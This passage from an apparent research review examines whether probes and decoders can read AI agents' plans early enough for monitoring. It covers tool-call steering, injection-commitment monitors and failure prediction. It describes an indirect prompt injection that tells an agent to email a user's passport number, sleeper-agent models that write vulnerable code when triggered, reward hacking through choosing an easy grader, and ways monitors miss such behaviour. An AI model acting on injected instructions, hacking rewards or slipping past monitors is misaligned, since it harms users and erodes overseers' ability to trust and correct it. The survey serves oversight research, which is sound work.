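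The eight next-action channels predicted the next move with an AUROC close to 1, but did not score highly for any other move. This result is the closest these studies come to testing a next-action decoder on a plan. A decoder trained on the next move would likely rely on these channels, because they predict that move best. It would then probably fail on later moves, even though other channels in the same network store the rest of the route.

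Testing which channels affect the next move wouldn't reveal the problem either. When Taufeeque and colleagues altered next-action channels, they managed to change the agent's action about 99% of the time, compared with 86% for the channels that store box movements. The path channels' greater importance showed up only over whole levels. Erasing what these channels had stored from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, whereas doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. The number of channels explains only part of this gap, because doing the same to 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut the share of levels solved by 41.3%.

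### A language model in a maze

Both of these networks were built for a single game, and their layout matches the board. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a language model, GPT-OSS 20B, which is one of the two models that Tatsat and Shater probed. The model had to reach a goal on grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, some open and some full of walls. The prompt showed the whole grid as text, with one token per square. The model reasoned briefly and named one move (up, down, left or right), then the software updated the grid and prompted it again. The model's moves were optimal 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% of the time on the largest.

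The model's activations contain a rough map of the grid. On 11 by 11 grids, a small nonlinear probe correctly classified about 76% of the squares as wall, open space, agent or goal, compared with 39% for a linear probe. The nonlinear probe often misplaced the agent or the goal, but by less than two squares on average. Some of these errors seem to be the model's rather than the probe's, because 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid would have been optimal on the decoded map. Overall, though, the model's moves fitted the real grid better than they fitted the decoded map, so the map is at best an imprecise version of what the model uses.

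The researchers trained decoders on 3,000 runs through the grids, validated them on another 600 and tested them on 300. The decoders took as input the activations of three tokens in one layer, either at the end of the prompt, before the model had reasoned about its first move, or at the end of its reasoning, just before it answered. They were trained to predict the sequence of moves the model went on to make, up to ten. The actual sequences averaged only 4.93 moves, so a "ten-move plan" was often much shorter.

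The decoders are small transformers with one, two or four layers, and they output all ten moves at once. A decoder that output moves one at a time could use its first guesses to predict the rest, for example by continuing in the same direction, and construct a route that wasn't in the activations. Outputting all the moves at once makes this harder, though a decoder with several layers may still be able to coordinate its predictions internally.

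Arghal and colleagues scored the decoders by prefix accuracy, the share of runs in which the decoder predicts all of the first N moves correctly. If the decoder predicts "right, right, up, up" and the model goes "right, right, up, left", the prediction counts as correct for N = 1, 2 and 3 but not for N = 4. The measure is strict because one early mistake makes every longer prefix wrong too.

The two-layer decoder did best overall. It predicted the first move with 41.5% accuracy before reasoning and 66.5% after. Readings taken after reasoning were more accurate for prefixes of up to four moves. For longer prefixes, readings taken before reasoning were more accurate, with 7.3% of runs correct for five moves, 5.0% for six and 3.8% for seven. The one-layer decoder predicted the first move with 45.5% accuracy before reasoning and 50.6% after, but its accuracy fell quickly as the prefixes got longer.

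### What 7.3% is worth

The decoder predicts five moves in a row correctly in 7.3% of cases. Random guessing among four options per move would succeed in 0.25⁵ of cases, or about 0.1%. A fairer comparison assumes that the decoder predicts every move as well as the first, at 41.5%, and that its errors are independent. It would then get all five right in 0.415⁵ of cases, or about 1.2%, which is about a sixth of the real figure.

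So the decoder's correct predictions cluster. Once it has the first move right, it must get each of the next four right about 65% of the time on average, since 0.415 × 0.65⁴ is about 7.4%. This could mean that the activations contain a coherent route, so a decoder that reads the beginning correctly tends to read the rest correctly too.

But a much simpler decoder could get the same score by predicting only the first move and repeating it, as in "right, right, right, right, right". If it gets the first move right 41.5% of the time, and the agent keeps going in the same direction 65% of the time at each of the next four steps, it also scores 7.4%.

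| Moves correct in a row | Random guessing | Independent moves at 41.5% | First move repeated, path straight 65% of the time | Two-layer decoder before reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 41.5% | 41.5% | 41.5% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 1.2% | 7.4% | 7.3% |
| 6 | 0.02% | 0.5% | 4.8% | 5.0% |
| 7 | 0.006% | 0.2% | 3.1% | 3.8% |

The 65% was chosen to fit the result at five moves, and the real share of straight steps may be lower. But it is plausible for grids with open areas and corridors, where a short route may need only one turn. To find out, researchers could score the repeating decoder on the same test runs, and score the real decoder separately on routes that turn within the first five moves. If the real decoder still predicts those routes well, including where they turn, it must be detecting more than a direction.

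Successes would also cluster if some grids were easier than others. Suppose the decoder gets each move right 93% of the time on one grid in ten and 36% of the time on the rest. Its average accuracy per move is then about 41.5%, and even if its errors within each grid are independent, it gets five moves in a row right in about 7.5% of runs. Both explanations could be partly true, since the easy grids may well be the ones with straight routes.

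On the other hand, the score may understate what the model has planned. If the goal is three squares to the right and two up on an open grid, there are ten shortest routes. A model that has decided only to head up and to the right might take any of them, so a decoder that detected this plan perfectly would still predict the exact route only about one time in ten. The model also chooses each move in a separate call, with fresh reasoning and some randomness, so it may abandon a route it had planned at the start. Researchers could find an upper limit on any decoder's score by running the model many times from the same grid and counting how often it takes the same route.

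The decoder might also plan the route itself, using the rough map in the activations. Arghal and colleagues argue that larger decoders should then do consistently better, and the four-layer decoder didn't. This is some evidence against the decoder planning, but a larger decoder trained on only 3,000 runs may overfit. The one-layer decoder's rapid decline could mean either that reading a route takes more computation than reading a single move, or that the larger decoders worked out part of the route themselves.

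### Does reasoning trade the route for the next move?

Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activations away from the general layout and the longer route, and towards the move it is about to make. In support of this, the first move became much easier to decode after reasoning, while the longer prefixes and the map became harder. The nonlinear probe's accuracy on the map fell from 75% to 60%. Such a shift would also make sense for this task, because the model has to name only one move and will see the whole grid again before the next.

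The evidence for the first half is stronger than for the second. A rise from 41.5% to 66.5% is large for a test set of this size. The crossover at five moves depends on far fewer cases, because 7.3% of 300 runs is only about 22, and a difference of a few runs could be chance. With the one-layer decoder, reasoning raised first-move accuracy by only five percentage points, so the size of the effect depends on the decoder as well as the model.

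Even the 66.5% is lower than it should be. The researchers note that by the end of its reasoning, the model gives almost all its probability to one move, so nearly all the information needed to predict that move should be available by the time the model writes it. Yet the best decoder missed the move in a third of runs. A decoder that misses so many nearly certain moves could easily miss a longer route too, so its low scores after reasoning are weak evidence that the model no longer encodes the route.

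The route may also be stored somewhere else. The decoder read only three tokens, at the end of the prompt in one condition and at the end of the reasoning in the other, so it would have missed a route that remained in the stored activations of other tokens or in the written reasoning. The results show that the route became harder to decode from the last few tokens, but they don't establish that the model had lost it.

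The narrower claim still matters for monitoring. The natural place to train a next-action decoder is just before an act, where it scores best. If other agents show the same pattern, that may also be one of the worst places to look for the rest of the plan. A monitor could read the route at the end of the prompt and the next act at the end of the reasoning. But this model did not need to retain its route after choosing a move. An agent that has to remember a plan through several steps might behave differently, and this experiment can't settle whether it would.

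### Reading without control

Arghal and colleagues also tried to change the model's moves by patching between pairs of 7 by 7 grids. The grids in each pair differed in the position of the agent or the goal, and no move was optimal on both. When they patched a single layer, the model's move didn't change in any of 456 attempts. This was true for all three layers they tried and for every set of tokens, including the ones their decoders read and the text of the grid. Patching all layers together changed the move, but only when they patched the grid tokens or the token just before the answer.

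In the Leela network, by contrast, patching one square in one layer was often enough to lower the probability it gave its best move. A likely reason for the difference is that the language model has the same information in many layers and at many tokens, so it can recover from a change to one of them. Because patching failed in the language model, the plan decoder has no causal evidence comparable to the rerouting experiments in Sokoban, though the failure doesn't show that the decoded information is useless to the model. The patches were also designed to change the next move, so even a success wouldn't have shown that the model was following the later moves the decoder read.

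None of these experiments tests time transfer in a language model. Arghal and colleagues trained their decoders on all ten positions, so the 7.3% is a result about retraining, not about applying a next-move decoder unchanged to later moves. The chess researchers also trained their probes on the future moves the probes were meant to predict. The Sokoban probes use one set of weights for near and far moves, but their training labels included both.

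The missing test would be easiest to run on the Sokoban agent. Researchers could train the single-square probe only on pushes that are one step away, freeze it, and measure its AUROC on pushes that are five, ten and twenty steps away. The agent's separate short-term and long-term channels suggest that the probe would work on the soonest pushes and get worse on later ones. In the maze, the test would need routes that turn, because on a straight route a frozen next-move decoder would predict the fifth move correctly without detecting any plan.

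## Evidence from tool-using agents: the next call and the links between calls

The agent in the maze only had to choose between four moves. Most agents in everyday use act by calling tools, so they have to decide whether to call one, which one, and with what inputs. In 2026, several groups decoded the first two decisions before the model had written the call. Another study tried to decode how the calls in a run depend on each other, which comes closer to decoding a plan.

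### Predicting a call before the reasoning starts

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, asked whether a model that reasons before acting has already decided what to do by the time it starts reasoning. They gave two open models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, requests from two benchmarks with lists of tools, and recorded whether each model called a tool. They then trained linear probes to predict this at nine positions, from just before the first token of reasoning to just after the last.

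Before the model began reasoning, the probes' AUROC was above 0.90 for all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 for three of them. It dipped about 5% of the way through the reasoning and was close to 1 by the end. The reasoning was often several hundred tokens long, so the call was much further ahead in tokens than the rhymes in couplets were. But it came at the end of the same step, so the probes were hardly predicting ahead in steps at all.

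The researchers also tested whether this signal affects the decision. They took the average activation before responses with a tool call, subtracted the average before responses without one, and added or subtracted a multiple of the difference while the model ran. The table shows how many of 100 decisions changed in each case at the strongest setting.

| Model and benchmark | Calls prevented | Calls induced |
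|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

Steering with a direction of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only tool available changed the volume. Qwen3-4B normally explained that it couldn't play music. When steered towards calling a tool, it generated a justification for setting the volume to 100 and did so.

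These results show that the direction influences tool calls, but not that the model had decided before it started reasoning. The researchers computed the direction from activations before the reasoning, but also applied it throughout the reasoning. When Qwen3-4B answered the When2Call requests without reasoning, the same steering prevented only 18% of calls and induced 29%. Much of the effect may therefore come from steering the reasoning.

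### Whether to call and which tool to call

In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-8B with its reasoning turned off and found that changing one verb in a request could change whether the model called a tool. It called a tool when asked to "write" a function, but replied in text when asked to "discuss" the function. They averaged the difference in activations over 300 such pairs of prompts, at one layer and at the last token before the reply. Adding this average difference at that single token in "discuss"-type prompts produced a call in every held-out case, and subtracting it in "write"-type prompts prevented every call.

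The vector came from coding requests, but it also worked in long conversations from a telecom benchmark, where the agent had 16 to 43 tools. Adding it turned 70.0% of text replies into tool calls, and subtracting it prevented 36.7% of calls. For a random vector of the same size, the figures were 0% and 1.5%.

Gong and colleagues also investigated what the vector represents. The instructions on how to format a tool call already made the model likely to call a tool. With a neutral verb, the average probability of a call was 0.85, and verbs like "discuss" reduced it to 0.004. The vector is roughly the reverse of this suppression. A high score along it may therefore mean only that nothing has stopped the model from calling a tool by default, which is a weak form of having decided to act.

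The choice of tool seems to involve other directions. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) averaged activations over two or three example requests for each tool. Adding the difference between two tools' averages to the model's activations made it name the second tool instead of the first in 56% to 78% of pairs across eight models. Adding random vectors did so in at most 3 of 210 pairs.

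At the last layer, this steering could change only the first token of the tool's name, so it never switched a model from "get_weather" to "get_news", which both start with "get". Stronger steering at a middle layer switched between tools with this kind of overlap in their names in 24 of 36 trials with Gemma 3 4B, but in none of 36 with a second model and 2 of 36 with a third.

*Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026) also describes a shared component for whether to call a tool, and separate parts for each tool and harness. This separation could help time transfer. Gong and colleagues' vector, which works for many tools, resembles the feature for "the moment has come" in the earlier example, while a vector for one tool resembles the feature for "cancel the hotel". If the travel program works this way, the vector for its cancellation tool might already be active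 at step 2, while the general calling vector stays inactive until a call is due. But these experiments measured the model only when it was about to choose between a call and a reply, so they can't show whether a tool's vector is active several steps earlier.

A tool vector might also respond to the request rather than to the model's choice. Wu, Wang and colleagues found that a text encoder given only the request identified the required tool about as well as the activations did. To separate these possibilities, they shuffled the list of tools, which sometimes made a model choose a different tool for the same request. In Gemma 3 4B, the decoder's reading matched the model's choice under the current order 172 times and its choice under the other order 75 times. In Qwen 3 4B, both counts were 76, and in Llama 3.1 8B they were 92 and 80. Only Gemma's result is good evidence that the decoder was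 detecting the model's own choice.

### Needing a tool is not deciding to call one

Other probes predict whether a tool is needed, which can differ from whether the model calls one. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, had six models answer questions without tools, and labelled a tool as necessary whenever a model failed. Linear probes predicted these labels from activations before the model wrote anything, with AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.96.

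The models still called tools when they didn't need them, so they were not using the useful information the probe had found. Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. When the researchers started each reply with a sentence giving the probe's prediction, for example that the model could solve the task directly, the number of calls fell by 38% across the models and accuracy fell by 1.7%.

The tool probe from Tatsat and Shater also predicts whether a tool is needed. Their risk probe gives a little information about the content of the next action. Its labels rate look-ups as low-risk, creating or changing records as medium-risk, and logging in, sending messages or running dangerous commands as high-risk. These labels describe the call the dataset treats as correct, so a high risk score doesn't show that the model intends to make a risky call.

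Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, trained separate probes on the same models to detect whether a tool was needed and whether the model would call it. They counted a tool as needed if the model got a question wrong at least once in ten attempts without it. Across four models, tool use didn't match need on 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of factual questions. On arithmetic, Qwen3-8B mostly erred by using the calculator when it didn't need to, while Llama 3.2 3B mostly erred by not using it when it needed to.

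Probes could often decode both whether a model needed a tool and whether it would call one, but the two probes' directions were nearly at right angles at the last token in the late layers. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the cosine between them at the final layer was −0.018 for arithmetic and 0.026 for factual questions. Cheng and colleagues conclude that models often recognise that they need a tool but fail to call one.

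The angle is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Qwen3-8B's counts on arithmetic give a correlation of only about 0.22 between needed and actual calls. Two accurate probes would therefore have to disagree on many problems, so they could hardly point in the same direction. The steering results are more informative. Pushing Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B along the calling direction corrected 66% to 100% of their mistaken decisions, depending on the model, the task and the type of mistake.

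For the travel program, a probe for need would resemble the decoder that infers the sensible plan from the facts. It could predict a cancellation even when the program plans to keep the room.

### When does a decision become readable?

*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) seems to conflict with the early predictions reported by Esakkiraja and colleagues. In its experiment, Qwen3-8B followed a conversation between several people and had to decide whether to speak or stay silent. Before the model reasoned, a probe predicted its decision with an AUROC of only 0.664, compared with 0.631 for a classifier given only the text. The probe's AUROC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 through three-quarters of the reasoning, then rose to 0.976 at the end.

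The type of situation, by contrast, was easier to decode before the reasoning than at the end. A probe was trained to identify which of five kinds of help the conversation called for, such as correcting a fact or defining a concept. Its accuracy fell from 0.506 before the reasoning to 0.335 at the end. Guessing would give 0.20, and probes trained on shuffled labels scored about 0.29. The model seems to encode the type of situation first and select a response to it later.

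Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the conflict. In a tool benchmark, the request and the list of tools often determine whether the model should call a tool. The no-call examples from BFCL, one of the two benchmarks that Esakkiraja and colleagues used, come from a separate set in which no tool fits the request. A probe can detect this mismatch before the model decides. Mendi and Bent's data had a similar problem, because many of the silent moments came from ordinary background dialogue. When they tested their early probe within a single type of situation, its score fell close to that of the text classifier.

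Even for the same task, the point at which a model's decision becomes readable also depends on how the model makes that decision. Mendi and Bent fine-tuned a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer immediately, and a probe could then predict its decision from the end of the prompt with an AUROC of 0.997.

| Study | What the label records | When the probe reads | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tatsat and Shater | The correct next action uses a tool | Before the step | 71% and 75% accuracy |
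| Sun and colleagues | The model fails without a tool | Before any output | AUROC 0.89 to 0.96 |
| Esakkiraja and colleagues | The model calls a tool | Before the reasoning | AUROC above 0.90 |
| Mendi and Bent | The model speaks | Before the reasoning | AUROC 0.664 |
| Mendi and Bent | The model speaks | After the reasoning | AUROC 0.976 |

The decision may have formed before the late rise. Earlier probes read only the current token and may have missed a decision stored elsewhere. By the time of the rise, the model had written out its reasoning, and the probe may have detected the conclusion in that text. The result also comes from 196 examples and four positions within the reasoning.

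Mendi and Bent also found that probes trained on three-line conversations were near chance on full conversations, even though the decision was the same and equally close. This could be a problem for time transfer. The travel program's transcript grows much more than this between steps 2 and 12, so a frozen probe could fail simply because the context is longer. However, the calling vector that Gong and colleagues found worked in contexts of 5,000 to 16,000 tokens, so the problem doesn't affect every decision.

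### Which earlier call feeds a later one

Sun and Kazakov (2026), in *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, studied relations between calls rather than single calls. They ran Qwen3-32B as a customer-service agent for a simulated shop, and 105 of its runs contained at least two tool calls. They counted one call as feeding a later one if a string of at least four characters from its result reappeared in the later call's inputs. For example, if the travel program looks up a booking reference at step 1 and uses it to cancel at step 12, those two calls would be linked.

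This gave 1,129 pairs of calls, 286 of which were linked. For each pair, the researchers took the activations at the end of both calls, averaged them over seven layers, and trained a linear probe to predict whether the earlier call fed into the later one. The probe's AUROC on held-out runs was 0.869.

Much of this score comes from the task being routine, since the agent usually finds the customer, looks up the order, and then changes or cancels it. A classifier given only the positions of the two calls and the length of the run scored 0.792. Adding the tool names raised this to 0.823, and adding overlaps in wording between results and inputs raised it to 0.830. The activations contain some further information, but the score is only about 0.04 higher than the best of these baselines.

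The probe did better on indirect links, where one call feeds a second and the second feeds a third. It scored 0.986 on these, while predicting from position scored 0.823. Sun and Kazakov caution that the unlinked pairs in this test were easier to recognise, so the higher score doesn't show that models represent long chains more clearly than direct links.

They argue that the probe detects the structure of the links rather than the particular values passed between calls. When they altered an identification number in one result and reran the agent, the decoded links matched the true ones almost as well as before (an effect size of 0.06). When they replaced a result with an empty one, the effect size was 0.87, but this figure is based on how much the decoded links changed between the two runs, not on how well they matched the true links. Measured by how well the links matched, emptying a result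 had an effect of 0.00. Only 32 of the 120 altered numbers were ones that a later call would have used.

A test on another benchmark, ComplexFuncBench, is more convincing. The researchers replayed fixed transcripts, so the agent couldn't respond to a change by making different calls. Swapping a value had almost no effect on the decoded links (0.018), but emptying a result had a large effect (0.702).

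The probe added nothing in TaskBench, where the model writes all its calls before any of them has run. It scored 0.888 on indirect links, against 0.891 for position alone. Sun and Kazakov had predicted this, because the order of the calls in such a list is nearly enough to identify the links. But this is also the setting where the links most clearly exist only as a plan, since there are no results yet to copy from. If the probe detected planned links, it might have shown some improvement over position here.

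### A planned link or a recognised one

A probe that reads both calls can't show whether the agent planned the link between them. In the shop experiment, the second reading came just after the later call ended, when the model had already written that call's inputs. Suppose the travel program has no plan at step 1, needs a booking reference at step 12, and finds it in the transcript. Its activations at the end of step 12 could show that the reference came from step 1, and the probe would detect a link. The probe could give the same result for a program that had planned from the start to use that reference.

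In another benchmark, ToolHop, the researchers took their readings at the first generation step, apparently before the model had written the call. The probe still scored 0.854 on direct links and 0.966 on indirect ones, so it probably doesn't depend on the finished inputs. But the reading for the later call came from that call's own step, when the earlier result was already in the transcript. At most, these scores show that the model was about to use the result, which is a proximal intention.

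The replayed transcripts also fit this explanation. When the researchers emptied a result, the later calls stayed the same but the probe's reading changed, as expected if the probe detects whether the available results could have supplied a call's inputs. The change could also reflect a revised plan that the fixed transcript prevented the model from carrying out, so this test can't rule out either explanation.

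Another test by Sun and Kazakov comes closer to detecting a plan. They trained a probe on single calls to predict whether any later call would use the result, and it scored 0.884 on 481 calls. The probe doesn't read the later call, so it does look ahead. But looking up a customer's ID nearly always leads to another call that uses the ID, whereas changing an order often ends the job. A classifier given only the tool's name and its place in the run might do just as well, and the researchers give no such baseline for this test. The probe also predicts only whether a later call will use the result, not which call or when.

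Sun and Kazakov then used patching to test whether the agent relies on these representations. They found 80 pairs of runs that began with the same sequence of tools but differed in one link, and replaced the earlier call's activations in one run with those from the other. This moved the probe's reading towards the other run by up to 0.016. Part of this shift was automatic, since the patch changed the probe's input. When they applied the probe only to the later, unpatched call, its reading moved 0.008 towards the other run at the same layer, and slightly away from it at another layer.

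The agent's next tool call never changed. Llama 3.3 70B gave the same result, although the probe's reading moved more. As in the maze, patching one layer may be too weak to change the call. Still, no experiment has shown that the decoded links guide the agent, whereas the steering experiments did show that the decoded choice to call a tool does.

### Testing the decoders further ahead

*Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) trains probes on two coding agents to predict properties that the agent's program will have up to 50 steps later. It fits a separate probe for each distance, which is retraining rather than time transfer. The agents edited the program only twice in a typical run, and if a program stays the same for many steps, a probe can predict its later properties by detecting its present ones. Predictions from the current program would therefore be a better baseline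 than chance.

The evidence is fairly strong for calls that are due now. Several small and medium-sized models have directions in their activations that predict a tool call, and researchers can change the call by pushing the activations along those directions. The directions therefore have something like the directive function that Williams requires of an intention. But in none of the experiments described here did researchers train a decoder on the next call, freeze it, and apply it even one call earlier.

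The customer-service runs would suit such a test because the agent usually starts with the same look-ups whether it goes on to cancel the order or modify it. Researchers could build a vector for each of these two tools from activations just before the tool is called, then apply the frozen vectors to activations from the look-ups. An AUROC above 0.5 during the look-ups would have to come from information about the later call.

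Researchers would also have to rule out the customer's message as the source of the readings, since customers often say what they want in it. The shuffling test could help here if researchers changed the order of the tools or search results, kept the requests where this changed the final call, and compared readings within each request. If the frozen vectors followed the agent's eventual choice, the request alone couldn't explain the match. But the order might only bias a choice the agent hasn't made yet, which researchers could check by rerunning the agent from each look-up.

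## Evidence from monitors meant to warn several steps early

In the experiments on choosing a tool, decoders read the model only when a call was due. Other decoders are meant to warn sooner, while there is still time to step in. Researchers measure how early a warning comes by its lead time, the number of steps between a monitor's first alarm and the harmful act. But a monitor that fires at step 1 of every run has the longest possible lead time and is useless, so what the alarm responds to matters just as much.

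### An alarm for the attack or for the act

Suppose the travel program opens a hotel's review page at step 5, and someone has hidden an instruction there to email the user's passport number to a stranger. This attack is called an indirect prompt injection. The program has been exposed to the instruction from step 5 on, but it is committed only if it is on course to send the email. A monitor that fires whether or not the program is committed detects the attack, which may be useful, but it doesn't detect a plan to send the email.

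Sinha (2026), in *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, measured the two separately in Qwen2.5-7B on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants such instructions in an agent's tool results. Sinha paired each of 40 user tasks with each of six injected goals, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and added 40 clean runs. The model made an unsafe call in 141 of the 240 attacked runs.

Sinha trained a simple probe in the obvious way, by contrasting the unsafe runs with all the others. The probe compares an activation vector with the average of each group. It flagged all 141 unsafe runs before the act, but it also flagged all 99 attacked runs in which the model did nothing wrong, and 18 of the 40 clean ones. Its AUROC was 1.000 for exposure (ranking those 99 attacked runs above the clean runs) but only 0.672 for commitment (ranking the 141 unsafe runs above the 99).

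Every unsafe run contains an injection and no clean run does, so a probe can score well just by detecting injections. Sinha removed this shortcut by retraining on attacked runs only. The same kind of probe then scored 0.763 for commitment, and a logistic probe scored 0.853. But a classifier that used only counts of words and word pairs in the visible text scored 0.855.

Each user task appears in six attacked runs. When Sinha kept all six runs of a task together in either the training set or the test set, the logistic probe averaged 0.795 and the text classifier 0.780, a difference so small that it could easily be due to chance.

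Sinha repeated the experiment on two other models, with 480 attacked runs each.

| Model | Exposure, trained on unsafe runs against all others | Commitment, same training | Commitment, retrained on attacked runs | Retrained, tasks kept together | Text only, tasks kept together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.000 | 0.672 | 0.853 | 0.795 | 0.780 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.282 | 0.835 | 0.896 | 0.856 | 0.806 |
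| OLMo-2-7B | 0.957 | 0.785 | 0.912 | 0.905 | 0.905 |

With the first kind of training, the probe learned something different in each model. In Mistral it learned commitment, but its scores for exposure were reversed, with clean runs scoring higher than attacked runs that stayed safe. Sinha notes that 313 of Mistral's 353 negative examples were attacked runs, so detecting the injection hardly helped to separate the classes. But a similar share of OLMo's negatives were attacked runs (279 of 319), and its probe learned both commitment and exposure, so the mix of examples can't be the whole explanation.

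Sinha concludes that the choice of training examples was the main obstacle to predicting commitment. The figures support this only partly, because the retrained scores in the table also come from a better type of probe. In Qwen, the new examples and the new type of probe each added about 0.09 to the score. In OLMo, the simple probe scored 0.785 before retraining and 0.792 after, so nearly all the improvement came from the type of probe.

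The same distinction applies to single replies. In *Latent Safety Probes*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained one probe to recognise harmful requests and another to predict unsafe responses, both reading the last token of the prompt. When a user asked Llama 3.1 8B for a graphic depiction of domestic violence, the first probe scored the request 0.998, the second scored it 0.069, and the model refused. The second probe's AUROC was 0.983 across the test set and 0.973 among harmful requests alone, so it did much more than detect harmful requests. On three other models, its AUROC was between 0.889 and 0.938.

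### A decision, or a prompt that usually works

A probe that predicts the unsafe call may be detecting that the model has decided to make it, but it may also be detecting a kind of injection that usually works on this model. The second possibility is hard to dismiss because the probe and the text classifier performed equally well in Sinha's experiment.

Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that a model computes its activations from its input, so they contain no information about later behaviour that the full input lacks. They can only make that information easier to extract. A probe may therefore outperform a text classifier only because the classifier is weak. For example, in Sinha's results a cruder text classifier scored only 0.673 when tasks were kept together, and comparing the probe with that classifier would have made the probe look much better than it was.

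Repeating the same case helps to separate the two possibilities. Gao ran an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B ten times on each AgentDojo case, with random sampling, and in some cases the agent carried out the injected goal in only some attempts. A monitor that only recognises persuasive injections can't predict which attempts these will be. On such mixed cases in the training data, adding activations to the text features made the predictions slightly worse, lowering AUROC by 0.047. This is evidence against the probe reading a decision, though the text features were strong and included forecasts from a model twice the size.

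The timing of Sinha's signal is also consistent with the probe detecting a prompt that usually leads to the act. The logistic probe scored 0.878 two steps before the act and 0.871 one step before. If the model had been deciding between those two steps, the later score should have been higher.

Two steps was also the longest lead the experiment allowed, because each run had only three steps and the unsafe call came at the third. All three steps were part of the same tool call. Sinha read the model after it had received the untrusted content, before it selected a tool, and before the tool ran. So the probe had to predict only the agent's next action, and the experiment tested nothing close to the travel program's ten-step plan.

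Gao tested a monitor over a longer span. It scores the agent's first request after the injected tool result, and the score is compared with whether the agent carries out the injected goal at any point in the rest of the run. Taking the highest score from each case's attempts, Gao got an AUROC of 0.803 with activations and 0.786 with text features.

Asking the model cannot replace using a probe. When Sinha showed Qwen the same context and asked how likely it was to comply, its answers predicted compliance with an AUROC of only 0.615, although it recognised the attacks almost perfectly. A guard like this would therefore score very well if it were tested only on telling attacked runs from clean ones, even though it is poor at predicting which runs end badly.

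### Runs that fail from the start

Some monitors predict an outcome many rounds away instead of a particular act. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, trained probes to predict whether an agent would fail its task, so that runs likely to fail could stop early and save computation. They tested three small models in TextCraft, where an agent follows recipes to craft an item, and WebShop, where it buys a product that matches a request. Each model ran 800 episodes in each environment. They trained a separate linear probe for each of the first six rounds, which read the last token of the action the agent had just written.

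In TextCraft, the first-round probe already had an AUROC of 0.86 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.81 for Qwen3 1.7B. A monitor of outward behaviour, based on features such as the length of the agent's output and the number of error messages so far, was barely better than chance in round 1 and became informative only around round 3 or 4. The probes needed more time in WebShop, where the AUROC for Qwen3 rose from 0.591 in round 1 to 0.896 in round 3, and the AUROC for Llama 3.2 3B was near chance for the first two rounds.

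A probe could predict failure from round 1 by detecting a bad plan the agent has adopted, or by detecting that the task is hard. Suppose an agent fails 86% of the time on half of the tasks and 14% of the time on the rest. A score based only on which half a task belongs to would have an AUROC of 0.86, the same as the best first-round result, even though it contains no information about the agent's plans.

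Ruan and colleagues tested each probe on tasks it had not seen in training, so it couldn't succeed by memorising tasks. It could still have learned that long recipes are difficult. Comparison with the behavioural monitor doesn't rule this out, because that monitor never saw the task description. The rise in WebShop is the strongest evidence against difficulty as the full explanation. A request is equally hard in rounds 1 and 3, so the later probes were probably picking up what the agent had done and found in the meantime.

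TextCraft has eight runs of every task, so researchers could run a better test on existing data by comparing failed runs only with successful runs of the same task. If the first-round AUROC dropped to 0.5, the probe was detecting task difficulty. If it stayed high, the probe was detecting something already going wrong in the individual run. That signal still might not reflect a plan, because agents don't normally intend to fail. A probe could detect that the agent has misread the recipe without revealing anything about the actions the agent plans to take.

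Ruan and colleagues also tried ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, where early stopping saved much less. The probe's AUROC was 0.815 for Qwen2.5 7B, but with a target of letting 95% of successful runs finish, stopping saved 10.7% of the tokens, compared with 45.0% in the best TextCraft setting. For Qwen3 1.7B, the AUROC was 0.764 and stopping saved only 2.4%. That model succeeded in just 106 of 477 attempts, too few successes to set a threshold that would reliably let successful runs finish.

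### Behaviour that waits for a trigger

In 2024, Anthropic applied probes to "sleeper agents", models that researchers trained to behave normally until a trigger appeared in the prompt, and then to do something harmful, such as writing vulnerable code. These models have something like a conditional plan, but it is a disposition in their weights rather than an intention they form during a run.

The researchers built the probes without examples of the trigger or the harmful behaviour. They used pairs of short exchanges, such as a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous, answered "yes" in one version and "no" in the other. The difference in activations between the two versions gave a direction, and scores along it separated prompts that would set off the harmful behaviour from those that wouldn't, with an AUROC above 0.99.

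The negative cases in this test are prompts without the trigger, so the high AUROC means that the probe almost always scored them lower than prompts with the trigger. It doesn't show that the probe could detect a sleeper agent while the trigger was absent. Testing that would require comparing a sleeper agent with an ordinary model on prompts without the trigger, and a monitor that performed perfectly on Anthropic's test could still fail to tell them apart. By the time the probe's score rises, the model is about to act on the trigger.

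Researchers had also trained this behaviour into the models on purpose, which may have made it unusually easy to detect. Later work reported that simple probes of this kind didn't generalise to deception that nobody had intended to train.

A probe can also respond to a disposition that the model is not currently acting on. In *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) fine-tuned models on different mixtures of normal data and examples of reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task. They then tested the models in a version of ALFWorld with added options such as choosing an easy grader. The average score on a reward-hacking probe was highest for the version of Qwen trained only on hacking examples, but the version trained on an equal mixture cheated more often, in 45% of cases.

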